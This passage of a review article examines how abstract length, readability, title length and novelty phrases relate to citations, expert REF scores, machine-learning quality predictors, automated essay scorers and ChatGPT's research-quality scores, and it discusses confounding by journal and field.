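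Weinberger and colleagues looked at sentences and words separately. In mathematics and physics, abstracts with shorter sentences had more citations, but so did abstracts with fewer common words. Shorter sentences make text easier to read and less common words make it harder, so a readability formula that combines the two could show no link to citations even though each has one. In the other disciplines, abstracts with shorter sentences did not have more citations.

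The preference for uncommon words may have little to do with difficulty. Readability formulas penalise long words such as "phosphorylation" and "characterisation". But a biochemist reads "phosphorylation" without effort and may type it into a search box, while "characterisation" is vague and much less useful to anyone searching.

Didegah and Thelwall calculated seven readability scores to guard against the weaknesses of any single formula. The scores were significantly correlated, so they concluded that the choice of formula was unlikely to matter. This is reasonable for most of them, but the Coleman–Liau index, which counts letters instead of syllables, correlated with the Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level at only 0.41 to 0.46. Two studies using those two measures on the same abstracts could easily disagree.

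Measuring whole papers adds further errors. *What a difference a colon makes* (Van Wesel, Wyatt and ten Haaf, 2013) is listed by Sienkiewicz and Altmann among the studies that link shorter titles to more citations. It extracted text from the PDFs of 2,016 articles in sociology, 6,957 in general and internal medicine and 23,676 in applied physics to study readability, title length and five other features. The extracted text included addresses, reference lists and page headers in the middle of sentences, and scanning errors turned "m" into "rn". Van Wesel and colleagues argue that the analysis is still reliable because articles from the same journal and year share these problems. That argument works for comparisons within a journal, but across journals a difference in page layout could look like a difference in readability.

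### Why the studies disagree

The largest source of conflict is whether a study compares papers within journals or across them. Take two imaginary journals that publish equal numbers of papers. Journal A's abstracts average 150 words and its papers average 40 citations. Journal B's abstracts average 250 words and its papers average 20 citations. Within each journal, abstract length has a standard deviation of 30 words, and 50 extra words go with two more citations. If an analyst ignores the journal and puts all the papers together, the slope is

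pooled slope = w × (slope within journals) + (1 − w) × (slope between journals)

where w is the share of the variance in length that lies within journals. Here the variance within journals is 30² = 900 and the variance between them is 50² = 2,500, so w is 900 ÷ 3,400, or 0.26. The slope within journals is +0.04 citations per word and the slope between them is −0.2, which gives a pooled slope of about −0.14. The analyst would report that 50 extra words go with seven fewer citations, although in both journals they go with two more.

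Journals differ in abstract length for reasons unrelated to individual papers. In *Abstracts of Cochrane reviews are getting longer*, Helbach, Wandscher and colleagues report that abstracts of systematic reviews from Cochrane, a large producer of medical reviews, had a median length of 507 words, compared with 249 for other systematic reviews. In a sample that pooled the two groups, abstract length would therefore partly indicate whether Cochrane had published the review.

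The sign also changes in Didegah and Thelwall's data on biology titles. On its own, title length had a tiny positive correlation with citations (0.021). Journals with higher impact factors had slightly longer titles (a correlation of 0.045) and many more citations (0.455). Multiplying these two correlations gives 0.020, so impact factor alone can account for nearly all of the correlation between title length and citations. Papers with longer titles also had longer abstracts and more references, both of which go with more citations. When the model held impact factor, abstract length and number of references fixed, the link between title length and citations became negative. However, journals with the same impact factor can have different title rules and readers.

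If a clear abstract helps a paper get into a better journal, and the journal brings it more readers, comparing papers within the same journal leaves out part of the benefit of good writing. It also leaves out some real differences in quality, because better journals tend to select better papers. Comparisons within a journal are still more useful for detecting a response to wording, since far fewer other things vary.

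The links with citations also vary by field, although less for abstracts than for titles. Weinberger and colleagues found that the link changed sign among the eight disciplines for only 3 of their 15 abstract features. Sienkiewicz and Altmann found that the link between title length and citations varied more between fields than chance would predict, and that grouping journals by field explained more of the variation than grouping them by impact factor.

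The type of document can distort a result in either direction. Review articles usually attract more citations than original research, so in a sample that contains both, a correlation may reflect differences in how the two kinds of abstract are written. Didegah and Thelwall avoided this by using only articles and conference papers. Publication year also matters, because early citation counts are noisy. Letchford and colleagues downloaded their data in late 2014, when the papers from 2013 were less than two years old, which may be one reason why the link with title length faded in the most recent years.

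### How much the features explain

Even the clearest of these links is weak. The next table shows Didegah and Thelwall's Spearman correlations between each feature and citations, before any adjustment for other factors. The figure in brackets is the squared correlation, which gives the share of the variation in citation ranks associated with the feature.

| Feature | Biology and biochemistry | Chemistry | Social sciences |
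|---|---|---|---|
| Title length | 0.021 (0.04%) | 0.107 (1.1%) | 0.014 (0.02%) |
| Abstract length | 0.153 (2.3%) | 0.148 (2.2%) | 0.122 (1.5%) |
| Flesch Reading Ease | −0.073 (0.5%) | −0.046 (0.2%) | 0.014 (0.02%) |
| Journal impact factor | 0.455 (20.7%) | 0.459 (21.1%) | 0.186 (3.5%) |

If you guessed which of two biology papers had more citations by always choosing the one with the longer abstract, a correlation of 0.15 means you would be right about 55% of the time. Choosing the paper from the journal with the higher impact factor would be right about 66% of the time. Choosing by readability or title length would be right barely more than half the time. Because the sample covers ten years and the correlations are not adjusted for the papers' age, the true correlations within a single year could be somewhat stronger.

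The shares for abstract length are not far below the 3.3% that Thelwall and Kurt found for ChatGPT's scores, so a grader could show a link about that strong just by ranking papers in much the same order as their citation counts.

### A randomised test with human readers

The findings above are all correlational, and randomised tests of how wording affects researchers are rare. *Do declarative titles affect readers' perceptions of research findings* reports a small trial that compared title styles and was inconclusive. It also notes how little research exists on how reporting formats affect readers.

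Jasmin Helbach and her colleagues at the University of Oldenburg published a much larger trial on abstract length in 2025. They used a review of two kidney stone treatments that had been published twice, with a 771-word abstract in Cochrane's database and a 277-word abstract in the journal *BJU International*. They recruited corresponding authors from recent systematic reviews by email and randomly assigned each of them to one of the two abstracts. The trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2024), lists 1,941 participants. Participants knew that the study was about abstracts but not that it was about their length.

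The main outcome was the share of people opening the link who read the abstract and clicked to continue. The researchers also recorded reading time and asked participants to rate how informative, accurate, attractive and concise the abstract was. Because assignment was random, the authors' prestige, the journal's reputation and the quality of the underlying study could not explain a difference between the groups.

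The trial is a limited test of length because the two abstracts also differ in content. The Cochrane version has room for more results and more detail about how certain they are, so it may deserve its higher rating for informativeness. The trial also used only one review, and continuing with a survey is very different from citing a paper. Longer abstracts could lose more readers and still collect more citations if the extra words help people find the paper.

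In the doctoral thesis *Reporting von systematischen Reviews*, Helbach (2025) concludes that 250 to 300 words seem to be enough for an informative abstract and recommends that journals adopt this length for every study design. Helbach and colleagues had already found that Cochrane's abstracts were growing longer without much improvement in how completely they covered the information that reporting guidelines ask for.

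*Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* used an LLM to rewrite the abstracts of 651 surgical trials from their full text and scored each version for completeness against CONSORT, the standard reporting checklist for trials. The original abstracts averaged 9.1 points out of 25, and the 250-word rewrites averaged 16.5. Another 50 words added only 0.7 points, so what the abstract covered mattered far more than those extra words.

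Language models may weaken the correlations in this literature. The large citation studies all use papers published before 2015, when a long and detailed abstract took an author some effort to write. A language model can now produce one in seconds, whether the trial is strong or weak.

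## The same features in expert judgement and in trained quality predictors

There is much less evidence on how surface features relate to expert scores than on how they relate to citations.

### What goes with higher expert scores

In *Factors associating with or predicting more cited or higher quality journal articles*, Kousha and Thelwall (2024) reviewed the evidence on citations and on expert scores separately. They found many studies linking title length, abstract length or readability to citations, but reported no findings on any of the three for expert scores.

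The reported factors mostly concern who did the research and where it appeared. In the UK, articles with higher expert scores tend to have more citations in every field, most clearly in the health, life and physical sciences. A journal's average citation rate correlated positively with REF 2021 scores in all 27 broad fields, at 0.11 to 0.43. The number of authors correlated with scores at 0.2 to 0.4 in medicine and the health, life and physical sciences, but hardly at all in engineering and the social sciences.

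Citations are weak evidence of soundness or originality, so the citation studies cannot substitute for studies of expert judgement. Kousha and Thelwall's 2026 study of ChatGPT reports correlations between style and expert scores, but most of these correlations use departmental average scores.

Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) had temporary access to the REF's confidential scores for individual articles. In *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?*, they found that longer articles tended to score higher in public health, while shorter ones did in chemistry, physics and earth sciences. In clinical medicine, five-page articles were the most likely to get 4\*, probably because some prestigious journals set tight page limits and put essential details in supplementary files. If the experts had simply rewarded length, longer articles would have tended to score higher in all these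 fields.

Some simple wording was also associated with higher scores. The word "we" appeared in the title, abstract or keywords of over 72% of 4\* articles but under 44% of those scored 1\* or 2\*. Phrases such as "here we show" were associated with high scores, and "this article" and "study" with low ones. Thelwall and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the house styles of prestigious journals, so the differences are weak evidence that the assessors were responding to the words.

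### An experiment with non-standard English

Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, tested whether wording itself affects expert opinion. They made two versions of each of four real abstracts. One followed the conventions of international academic English. For the other, a native Chinese speaker translated the abstract into Chinese and a second translated it back. The researchers then corrected any changes to the scientific content but kept the English noticeably non-standard. In one abstract, for example, "bilingual children" became "bilingual child".

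The researchers recruited scholars in language and communication sciences online and asked them to rate each abstract's scientific quality on a five-point scale. Of the 102 people who responded, 37 rated all four abstracts, 16 rated some, and 43 rated none. The other six, who were the first to respond, never saw the abstracts because of a survey error.

Abstracts in non-standard English received lower ratings (p = 0.048). In the statistical model, their odds of being rated above any given point on the scale were about 0.26 times those of abstracts in standard English. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from 0.07 to 0.99, so the true effect could be very large or almost nothing.

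A second survey error further weakened the comparison. Each half of the participants should have seen a different pair of abstracts in non-standard English. Instead, one half saw abstracts 1 and 3 in that form, and the other half saw four standard abstracts. When the researchers compared only the two abstracts that appeared in both forms, the estimated effect was about half as large and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.21). Only one of those abstracts showed a clear drop.

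The most persuasive analysis compared the two pairs of abstracts within each group. Abstracts 1 and 3 had lower ratings than the other pair only among people who saw them in non-standard English, which suggests that the language lowered the ratings, not the research. However, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the data, and they call their results statistically inconclusive. They also did not check whether readers understood both versions equally well.

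The experiment changed grammar but left the usual surface features almost the same. The paper prints only one opening sentence in both versions. Each version has 38 words and their syllable counts differ by one, so a readability formula would score them almost identically. If the effect is real, experts respond to aspects of wording that these formulas don't measure.

The American Society for Microbiology's 2025 overview, *Linguistic Bias and the Science Lost in Translation*, describes linguistic bias in science as well documented, which is a stronger claim than this experiment supports. In some of the studies the overview covers, reviewers gave better ratings to authors they took to be native speakers, but their views of the author's country may explain part of the difference. Hiding the authors' identities evened out the ratings, so those reviewers may have been reacting more to the author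 than to the prose.

### Predicting REF 2021 scores

Before LLM graders became common, researchers trained statistical models to reproduce expert scores. *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the REF report, describes the largest such test for research articles. The team received provisional scores for 148,977 journal articles and matched most of them to records in Scopus. The main analysis used 84,966 articles from 2014 to 2018, all with abstracts of at least 500 characters and at least two years to collect citations. Because few articles scored 1\*, the team merged 1\* and 2\*, leaving three possible scores to predict.

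The models had up to 1,000 inputs, which the team tested in three sets:

- The first set had nine inputs: the article's citations, its numbers of authors, institutions and countries, three measures of its authors' track records, its page count and the Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level of its abstract.
- The second added the journal's average citation rate.
- The third added 990 text inputs, made up of journal names and of words and short phrases from titles and abstracts.

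Thelwall and colleagues chose the text inputs with a chi-squared test, which measures how unevenly a word is spread across the three score groups. A word equally common in all three would not help predict the score. They left out title length because it seemed too superficial and earlier results were mixed. Abstract length was not an input either, although the 500-character minimum removed the shortest abstracts.

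The team tested 32 algorithms, and random forests and gradient boosting were usually the most accurate. Both combine many decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions such as whether an article has more than five authors. A random forest builds its trees separately on random samples of the data and combines their predictions. Gradient boosting builds them one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. For the main results, the team trained each algorithm on half of the articles in a subject, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results of ten random splits.

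Raw accuracy can be misleading, because always guessing the most common score may already be right half the time. Thelwall and colleagues therefore reported

accuracy above baseline = (accuracy − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the share of articles with the most common score. The best result was an accuracy of 72%, which was 42% above the baseline. These figures imply a baseline of about 52%, since (0.72 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48 is 0.42. The model therefore removed about two-fifths of the errors that constant guessing would make.

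Economics and six subjects in the health and physical sciences reached at least 30% above the baseline. In the arts and humanities and most of the social sciences, the models did little better than guessing. The correlations between predicted and actual scores show a similar pattern.

| Subject | Articles | Correlation with expert scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 7,274 | 0.56 |
| Economics and econometrics | 1,083 | 0.51 |
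| Biological sciences | 4,728 | 0.51 |
| Computer science and informatics | 3,292 | 0.38 |
| Engineering | 12,511 | 0.27 |
| Sociology | 949 | 0.18 |
| Law | 1,166 | 0.10 |
| Philosophy | 426 | 0.07 |

Small samples explain only some of the poor results. Engineering had the most articles, but its correlation was half that of economics, which had fewer than a tenth as many articles. Engineering covers very different kinds of research, and a feature that goes with good work in one branch may be unrelated to quality in another.

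Comparing the input sets gives some indication of what the models relied on. In most subjects, predictions were most accurate with all 1,000 inputs. The main exception was chemistry, where the nine basic inputs did best. Journal citation rates had been important in early tests, and the team added journal names after examining the first models' errors. Readability was in all three sets, so comparing them cannot show how much it contributed, though the team expected only a small benefit from it.

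The text inputs seem to have worked mainly by identifying the journal. For example, *Lancet* journals include funding details in their abstracts, and "funding" was among the words most strongly associated with high scores in medicine. The pneumonia system similarly recognised the hospital from a metal token in the X-ray. Some terms, such as "randomly assigned", related more closely to the research itself because they indicate a strong study design.

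An article's journal is only a rough guide to its score. Two REF articles from the same journal had the same score 48.7% of the time, compared with about 39% for two articles picked at random from the whole collection. No journal with more than 50 submitted articles had the same score for over 90% of them. A model that relies on a journal's style will therefore misjudge many of that journal's articles.

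The team obtained the full text of 59,194 articles and added counts of words, characters, figures and tables as features, but accuracy fell. The smaller training sets and errors in the extracted text may partly explain the drop, so this result doesn't prove that the counts were uninformative.

### Why the team advised against using the predictions

Thelwall and colleagues recommended further pilot testing but advised against using the predictions to help decide scores. Their main concern was the effect on universities. In clinical medicine, universities' actual and predicted total scores had a correlation of 0.998, partly because a university that submits many more articles will have a much larger total almost regardless of how accurate the predictions are. The correlation for average scores per article was 0.895.

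Even the more accurate predictions could change results that affect funding. If the model scored half of the older articles and experts scored everything else, the overall score of a small submission could shift by up to 8%, and shifts of up to 2% were common for the largest submissions. The errors also tended to hurt the strongest departments, because any error on an article that deserves 4\* lowers its score.

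The team tried to keep only the predictions most likely to be right. In the most effective version, experts would score a random tenth of the articles, and the model would predict scores for the rest. Experts would then score the articles with the least certain predictions, and the team would retrain the model, repeating these two steps until the model was about 85% accurate. This would have reduced the experts' reading by only 3,688 articles, about 2.5% of those supplied.

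The 85% target was a rough estimate of how often experts agree, based mainly on archaeology, where 44 articles had been submitted more than once and the scores matched 86.4% of the time. Most other panels appeared to have checked for duplicates and made the scores consistent, so their agreement rates were artificially high. When different subject panels scored the same article, they agreed only about 59% of the time, perhaps partly because panels apply different criteria. A model's accuracy therefore depends on whose judgement it is meant to reproduce.

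The most accurate predictions also conflicted with policy because they needed journal citation rates. The UK's national research funder had signed the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which opposes using journal metrics in place of judging individual articles. Kousha and Thelwall give this conflict as the reason for not recommending the predictions even to support human reviewers. Thelwall and colleagues also warned that using the predictions would encourage researchers to join large, successful teams, work in highly cited areas and favour prestigious methods.

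### Project Essay Grade and the dispute over length

Automated essay scoring faced the same problems decades earlier. In the 1960s, the American educational researcher Ellis Page developed Project Essay Grade, a program that predicted the scores human graders would give to student essays. Clerical staff typed the essays onto punched cards for an IBM computer, which could count words and punctuation but could not follow an argument.

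Page distinguished between "trins" and "proxes". A trin is an intrinsic quality that a human grader cares about, such as good word choice. A prox is something measurable that approximates it. In an example from Open Oregon's *Robo-Grader*, the share of uncommon words is a prox for word choice. Other proxes included average word length and the number of semicolons. The early program used thirty variables and combined them in a weighted sum:

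predicted score = b₀ + b₁ × prox₁ + b₂ × prox₂ + … + b₃₀ × prox₃₀

The weights came from regression on essays that people had already graded. A later test, described by Education Week (1995), used 1,314 essays from a teacher-licensing exam, each rated by at least two people. The researchers used 1,014 of the essays to tune the program and the other 300 to check its predictions.

Length is a natural prox because human graders tend to give longer essays higher scores, as Education Week noted. A student with more ideas usually writes more in a fixed time, so length can be a sign of quality. Length can also influence graders directly. Page did not need to separate these possibilities, since either would make length useful for predicting scores. Measurement Incorporated, which scores writing tests for US states, bought Page's program in 2003.

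Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, became the best-known critic of such systems. In 2005 he examined sample essays for the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and told *The New York Times* that grading them by length alone would be right over 90% of the time. People had graded those essays, so his criticism was at first about human scoring.

Perelman then tested e-rater, a scoring program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS). *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that he padded a 716-word essay with nonsensical sentences and received the top score of 6, while a well-argued essay of 567 words received a 5. This comparison is weak evidence about length, since the two essays also differed in other ways. In 2014 he and a group of students used BABEL, a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense, to generate essays that received high scores from commercial systems.

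ETS replied that most students could not absorb all of Perelman's advice, and that those who could were showing the kind of thinking the test was meant to reward. This may be true of varied vocabulary and complex sentences, but adding irrelevant sentences takes little skill. A better defence is that in high-stakes exams such as the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, a person also scored each essay, and another person scored it if the first disagreed widely with e-rater. This protects against obvious nonsense, but less against padding that also impresses people. ETS researchers later developed a filter for BABEL essays, but students' padding is harder to recognise than nonsense from a single program.

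Perelman's statistical criticism, published in 2014, was that scoring programs gave length far more weight than human graders did. He based it on data from a comparison of nine scoring systems, whose organisers had concluded that the best systems matched human graders. A stronger correlation with length is not enough to support his claim, because regression produces one automatically. For any feature included in an ordinary linear regression, in the data used to fit it,

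correlation of prediction with feature = (correlation of human score with feature) ÷ R

where R is the correlation between the predictions and the human scores. The regression leaves no linear relationship between the feature and the prediction errors, so predictions and human scores have the same covariance with the feature. But the predictions vary less, which makes their correlation with it higher. If length correlates at 0.6 with human scores and R is 0.8, length will correlate at 0.75 with the predictions.

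The increase still matters to students. An original argument may raise a human grader's score without changing the features the program measures, so it doesn't raise the program's score. Length therefore has more influence on the program's ranking, even if an extra hundred words adds no more to the program's score than to a human grader's.

### Why trained predictors keep shortcuts

The REF models and Project Essay Grade both learned from past scores, and training of this kind favours whatever reduces prediction error. Suppose a model's errors so far are e, measured as actual score minus prediction, and an analyst considers adding a feature x with weight w. Taking both e and x to have an average of zero, the new average squared error is

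Var(e) − 2w × Cov(e, x) + w² × Var(x)

This is smallest when w = Cov(e, x) ÷ Var(x), and the improvement is Cov(e, x)² ÷ Var(x), so any feature correlated with the remaining errors gets some weight. The calculation is the same whether the feature is part of quality, a sign of quality, a marker of the journal or something that biased the original graders. Testing on new articles removes features that helped only by chance, but it keeps a shortcut that works equally well on them.

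The word "we" shows how such a shortcut can fail. In a collection with equal numbers of 4\* articles and articles scoring 1\* or 2\*, an article containing "we" would have about a 62% chance of being 4\*, based on the REF percentages, compared with 50% for an article chosen at random. If every author then added the word, a model trained on the old articles would overrate the weaker new articles.

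Features differ in how easily authors can change them. Anyone can add "we" or split a long sentence, but citations have to come from other researchers. An author can honestly write "randomly assigned" only after running a randomised study, so an incentive to use that phrase might improve the research.

Predictors can also fail when nobody is gaming them. The REF models were less accurate on articles from a different year, and accuracy fell further as the gap widened. Research topics change, and a model trained before a new virus appears has no weights for the words that describe it. Retraining can correct this, but experts must first score another batch of articles.

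## Which text features go with high scores from LLM graders of research

An LLM grader has no list of inputs that people can check for readability or title length, as they could with the REF prediction models. To find out which features go with its scores, researchers have to get it to score thousands of texts, measure the features separately and compare the two. Most of the large studies have given ChatGPT only titles and abstracts. In these studies, prose that is harder to read goes with higher scores in most subjects, while the results for length depend on which articles are in the sample.

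### Abstract length

Thelwall and Kurt had GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap version of ChatGPT, score 117,650 articles from 26 fields, published in five years between 2003 and 2023. All were from journals that Scopus assigns to a single field, and each journal contributed the same number of articles in each of those years. For each field, they regressed the score on the publication year, the first author's country and the combined length of the title and abstract. Longer text went with higher scores in all 26 fields, and the link was statistically significant in 23.

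Abstract length is modestly linked to scores. Alone, it accounted for between 0% and 11.7% of the variation in scores, depending on the field and year. The average was 3.3%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.18 and slightly below the 3.6% for publication year. Abstract length, publication year and country together accounted for 12%.

These figures describe single ChatGPT scores, which vary a lot at random. Thelwall and Kurt suggest that averaging 30 scores per article might double the correlations with citations. If averaging also doubled the correlation with length, length would account for about 13% of the variation in scores, four times as much as before. Averaging repeated scores to improve a ranking may therefore also make the ranking follow length more closely.

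Thelwall and Kurt's 2024 preprint attributed the link between longer abstracts and higher ChatGPT scores mainly to better journals allowing longer abstracts and to short, weaker articles in the sample. In the version published in 2025, they still conclude that most of the link exists because better articles have longer abstracts, but they attribute part of it to ChatGPT having more text to analyse.

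More text can legitimately help a grader, but the extra information should help it identify weak studies as well as strong ones. If longer abstracts raised scores regardless of what the extra text contained, the grader would be rewarding the amount of information or treating missing details as flaws in the research.

Kousha and Thelwall got a different result with their 99,277 REF articles. Longer abstracts went with significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 22 of the 34 subjects and with lower scores in 7. The positive correlations included history (0.218), philosophy (0.214) and English (0.194). The negative ones included biological sciences (−0.188) and clinical medicine (−0.311). In a random pair of clinical medicine articles, the one with the shorter abstract had the higher ChatGPT score about 60% of the time. But in Thelwall and Kurt's data, longer abstracts in medicine went with higher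 scores even within the same journals, with an average correlation of 0.195 for 2023.

The results most likely conflict because the studies used different kinds of articles. Thelwall and Kurt's sample included many minor and national journals, where a short abstract often belonged to a case report or a summary for local practitioners, so it could indicate a weak article. Kousha and Thelwall's data include few articles of that kind, because UK departments submitted their best work to the REF. Among strong articles, a short abstract can be a sign of prestige, since journals such as *Science* and *Cell* ask for abstracts of no more than about 150 words. Thelwall and Kurt allowed only one field per journal, which excluded multidisciplinary journals such as *Science*.

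Kousha and Thelwall suggest that structured abstracts and strict word limits in medical journals explain the negative result. Comparing articles within each journal would test either explanation, but they report correlations only for whole subjects.

The studies also differ in their methods, but these differences are less likely to have reversed the result. Kousha and Thelwall's looser filter for short abstracts should have left in more letters and brief reports, which would raise the correlation. They also averaged the scores of three models, which would normally strengthen a correlation without changing its sign.

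A fixed reward for length cannot be the main cause of both results, because it would also have raised scores for long abstracts in clinical medicine. Departmental REF scores were significantly linked to abstract length in 15 subjects, and in 12 of these, longer abstracts went with lower scores. If stronger REF articles tend to have shorter abstracts, a reward for length could still exist but be partly hidden. The positive correlations in the humanities are therefore more likely to reflect length bias than the overall pattern suggests, although neither study tests this directly.

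### Harder prose

The results for readability are more consistent. Kousha and Thelwall found that abstracts with a higher Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level had significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of the 34 subjects and lower scores in only one. Departmental REF scores, their substitute for expert scores, rose with grade level in 9 subjects and fell in 6. In engineering, for example, grade level had a correlation of 0.215 with ChatGPT scores and 0.073 with departmental scores, and in chemistry the correlations were 0.212 and 0.083.

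ChatGPT's scores were more consistently associated with word length than with grade level. More syllables per word were associated with significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 28 subjects, including physics (0.262), where the association with departmental scores was much weaker.

The comparison depends on how well the departmental scores represent expert opinion. In six health and life science subjects, Kousha and Thelwall could also use Thelwall's own scores for 500 articles per subject. The table gives the correlations with grade level from both sets of data. (The preprint's tables for grade level and syllables per word have each other's titles, as the figures quoted in its text show.)

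| Subject | ChatGPT, 500 articles | Thelwall's scores, same articles | ChatGPT, all articles | Departmental scores, all articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.329 | 0.124 | 0.353 | 0.069 |
| Public health | 0.218 | 0.037 | 0.185 | 0.003 |
| Allied health professions | 0.291 | 0.072 | 0.285 | 0.071 |
| Psychology | 0.294 | 0.137 | 0.244 | 0.057 |
| Biological sciences | 0.058 | 0.019 | 0.113 | 0.013 |
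| Agriculture | 0.342 | 0.168 | 0.322 | 0.177 |

On average, grade level correlated at 0.26 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.09 with Thelwall's scores for the same articles. Noise in Thelwall's scores could explain this gap without any bias in ChatGPT, but only if ChatGPT's scores correlated with quality nearly three times as strongly as his did. For example, if ChatGPT's scores correlated at 0.5 with quality, his would have to correlate below 0.2. He is an experienced evaluator, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

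However, Thelwall is an information scientist, and these are medical and biological articles. An outsider might score a dense immunology abstract lower because it is hard to follow, while immunologists would read it easily, so part of the gap could come from Thelwall's reaction to difficult prose. The samples are also small. With 500 articles, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.09, so the small difference in biological sciences could easily be chance.

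Using departmental averages instead of individual scores makes ChatGPT's apparent preference for long sentences look more distinctive than it is. The average correlation with words per sentence fell from 0.07 for Thelwall's scores to 0.02 for the departmental ones, while ChatGPT's changed only from 0.20 to 0.17. Kousha and Thelwall conclude that departmental averages can support the same inferences as individual scores. This is roughly right for grade level, where the average correlation fell only from 0.09 with Thelwall's scores to 0.07 with the departmental ones.

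The results for modern languages and linguistics are harder to attribute to noise. Departments whose abstracts had longer sentences tended to have lower REF scores (a correlation of −0.198), while ChatGPT's scores had little or no link with sentence length. A departmental average is a crude measure of a single article's quality, so noise should have made the REF correlation the weaker of the two. ChatGPT may give higher scores for long sentences, enough to offset whatever makes these articles weaker. Alternatively, departments may differ in their mix of literary scholars and linguists, who write differently, and that mix could affect both sentence length and REF scores.

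Topic could also explain some of the link between long words and high scores. Kousha and Thelwall review studies of tourism and of library and information science in which ChatGPT gave higher scores to articles with complex statistics or technical terms and lower scores to survey research. An abstract about a molecular mechanism has longer words than one about a patient survey. If ChatGPT gives higher scores to the first kind of research, its scores will rise with syllables per word even if style has no effect on them. Those higher scores might be justified or might reflect a separate bias, but editing the abstract would not produce them.

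In clinical medicine, the format of the abstract may also affect scores. Structured abstracts tend to be longer, and they often contain fragments such as "Design: randomised trial", which shorten the average sentence. If ChatGPT gave lower scores to articles with structured abstracts, its scores would rise with sentence length and fall with abstract length, and both patterns appear in the data. Kousha and Thelwall did not measure abstract structure, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

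ChatGPT probably did not acquire the pattern just by ranking articles by citations. In several biomedical and physical science subjects where its scores rose with grade level, grade level correlated more weakly with citations, and usually negatively. This differs from Sienkiewicz and Altmann's finding that harder abstracts tend to have more citations, but they compared articles within each journal, while Kousha and Thelwall compared articles across journals. Letchford and his co-authors had found that journals with simpler abstracts tended to have slightly more citations.

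Kousha and Thelwall offer some possible reasons for a preference for complex prose. ChatGPT's training data may have included many poor, plainly written manuscripts, leading it to associate plain language with weak research. It may also have learned the general human tendency to be impressed by complex language. They tested neither idea. Fluent English is a less likely explanation, at least for published work, because Thelwall and Kurt found no clear advantage for first authors from English-speaking countries over those from Italy, France or Germany.

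An early study, *Can ChatGPT be used to predict citation counts* (de Winter, 2024), avoids differences between journals by using abstracts from only one, *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that covers all of science. In April 2023, de Winter had GPT-4 rate 2,222 abstracts from 0 to 100 on each of 60 adjectives, such as "rigorous", "accessible" and "dull". The ratings were unreliable, with an average correlation of 0.27 between repeated ratings of the same abstracts, so de Winter averaged four runs. A principal component analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together, then reduced the 60 adjectives to three scores.

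| Feature of the abstract | Quality and reliability | Accessibility and understandability | Novelty and engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level | −0.01 | −0.21 | 0.25 |
| Number of words | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

GPT-4 tended to rate abstracts that were harder to read as more novel and engaging, but not as more rigorous or reliable. Every article appeared in the same journal, so the journal's reputation cannot explain this, though differences between subjects could. REF-style scores combine originality with rigour and significance, so a link between readability and the overall score could arise mainly through originality. Kousha and Thelwall's readability results don't show whether it does.

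The correlation of −0.21 also shows that GPT-4's idea of an accessible abstract was only weakly related to the readability formula. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. It used six open-weight models to rate the readability of every abstract from NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, between 1987 and 2024. The models' ratings stayed roughly flat until 2022 and then rose, while readability measured by classical formulas showed a sustained decline. The paper suggests that LLM judges give little weight to the long words and sentences that the formulas penalise, and favour the fluent style of AI writing assistants.

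If so, the correlations with grade level don't establish that ChatGPT prefers difficult writing, because a model can give high scores to polished, technical abstracts without treating them as difficult to read.

### Claims of novelty

De Winter noticed that one abstract had a high originality rating, seemingly because it contained the words "We present novel …". Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, looked for the same pattern in 99,245 REF articles. They extracted 30,303 common three-word phrases from the abstracts and used Gemma 3, a small open-weight model, to pick out 810 that might signal a novelty claim. They then rated those phrases independently and kept the 282 that both considered clear signals, such as "the first attempt" and "an innovative approach".

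At least one of the phrases appeared in 17.5% of abstracts. These abstracts had higher average ChatGPT scores in all four of the REF's broad subject groups. The difference ranged from 0.080 points in health and life sciences to 0.106 in the social sciences, on a scale where each star is one point.

Kousha and Thelwall also had separate scores for originality, significance and rigour from one of the models, ChatGPT-5 mini. In health and life sciences, abstracts with a novelty phrase scored 0.116 points higher for originality but only 0.023 higher for significance and 0.002 higher for rigour. The difference was largest for originality in 30 of the 34 subjects, and the other four were arts and humanities subjects with few such phrases.

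Length or polish alone should have raised all three scores, so the contrast between them helps to rule out those explanations. Length could otherwise have produced the difference in overall scores because, as Kousha and Thelwall point out, longer abstracts have more room for a novelty phrase. The pattern suggests that ChatGPT responds more specifically to claims of originality, a quality that graders are expected to assess under the REF criteria. The study cannot show whether the claims were true, and ChatGPT could not check them against the full papers because it was given only titles and abstracts. If the articles really did report firsts, the same pattern would appear even if ChatGPT could recognise originality without the phrase.

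Some novelty phrases were much more strongly linked to originality scores than others. Among abstracts with at least one novelty phrase, those containing "report the first" scored 0.348 points higher than those without it, while the difference for "for the first" was only 0.094. "Report the first" usually introduces the study's own main result, while "for the first time" can describe a minor step or even a patient's first visit to a clinic. ChatGPT may therefore be responding to the surrounding sentence rather than to the word "first" alone. Subject could also explain the difference, because some fields use one phrase more than the other.

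Kousha and Thelwall also compared each article's percentile rank under ChatGPT with its rank under departmental REF scores. Articles with novelty phrases gained more from ChatGPT's ranking than articles without them in 33 of the 34 subjects, and the difference was statistically significant in 26. In clinical medicine, an article with a novelty phrase gained more than an article without one about 54% of the time.

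This result adds less than it seems to. The gain is the ChatGPT rank minus the departmental rank, and articles from the same department have much the same departmental rank regardless of their abstracts. If ChatGPT scores articles with novelty phrases higher, those articles will usually show a gain, even if experts would also have scored them higher individually.

### Full papers at a machine-learning conference

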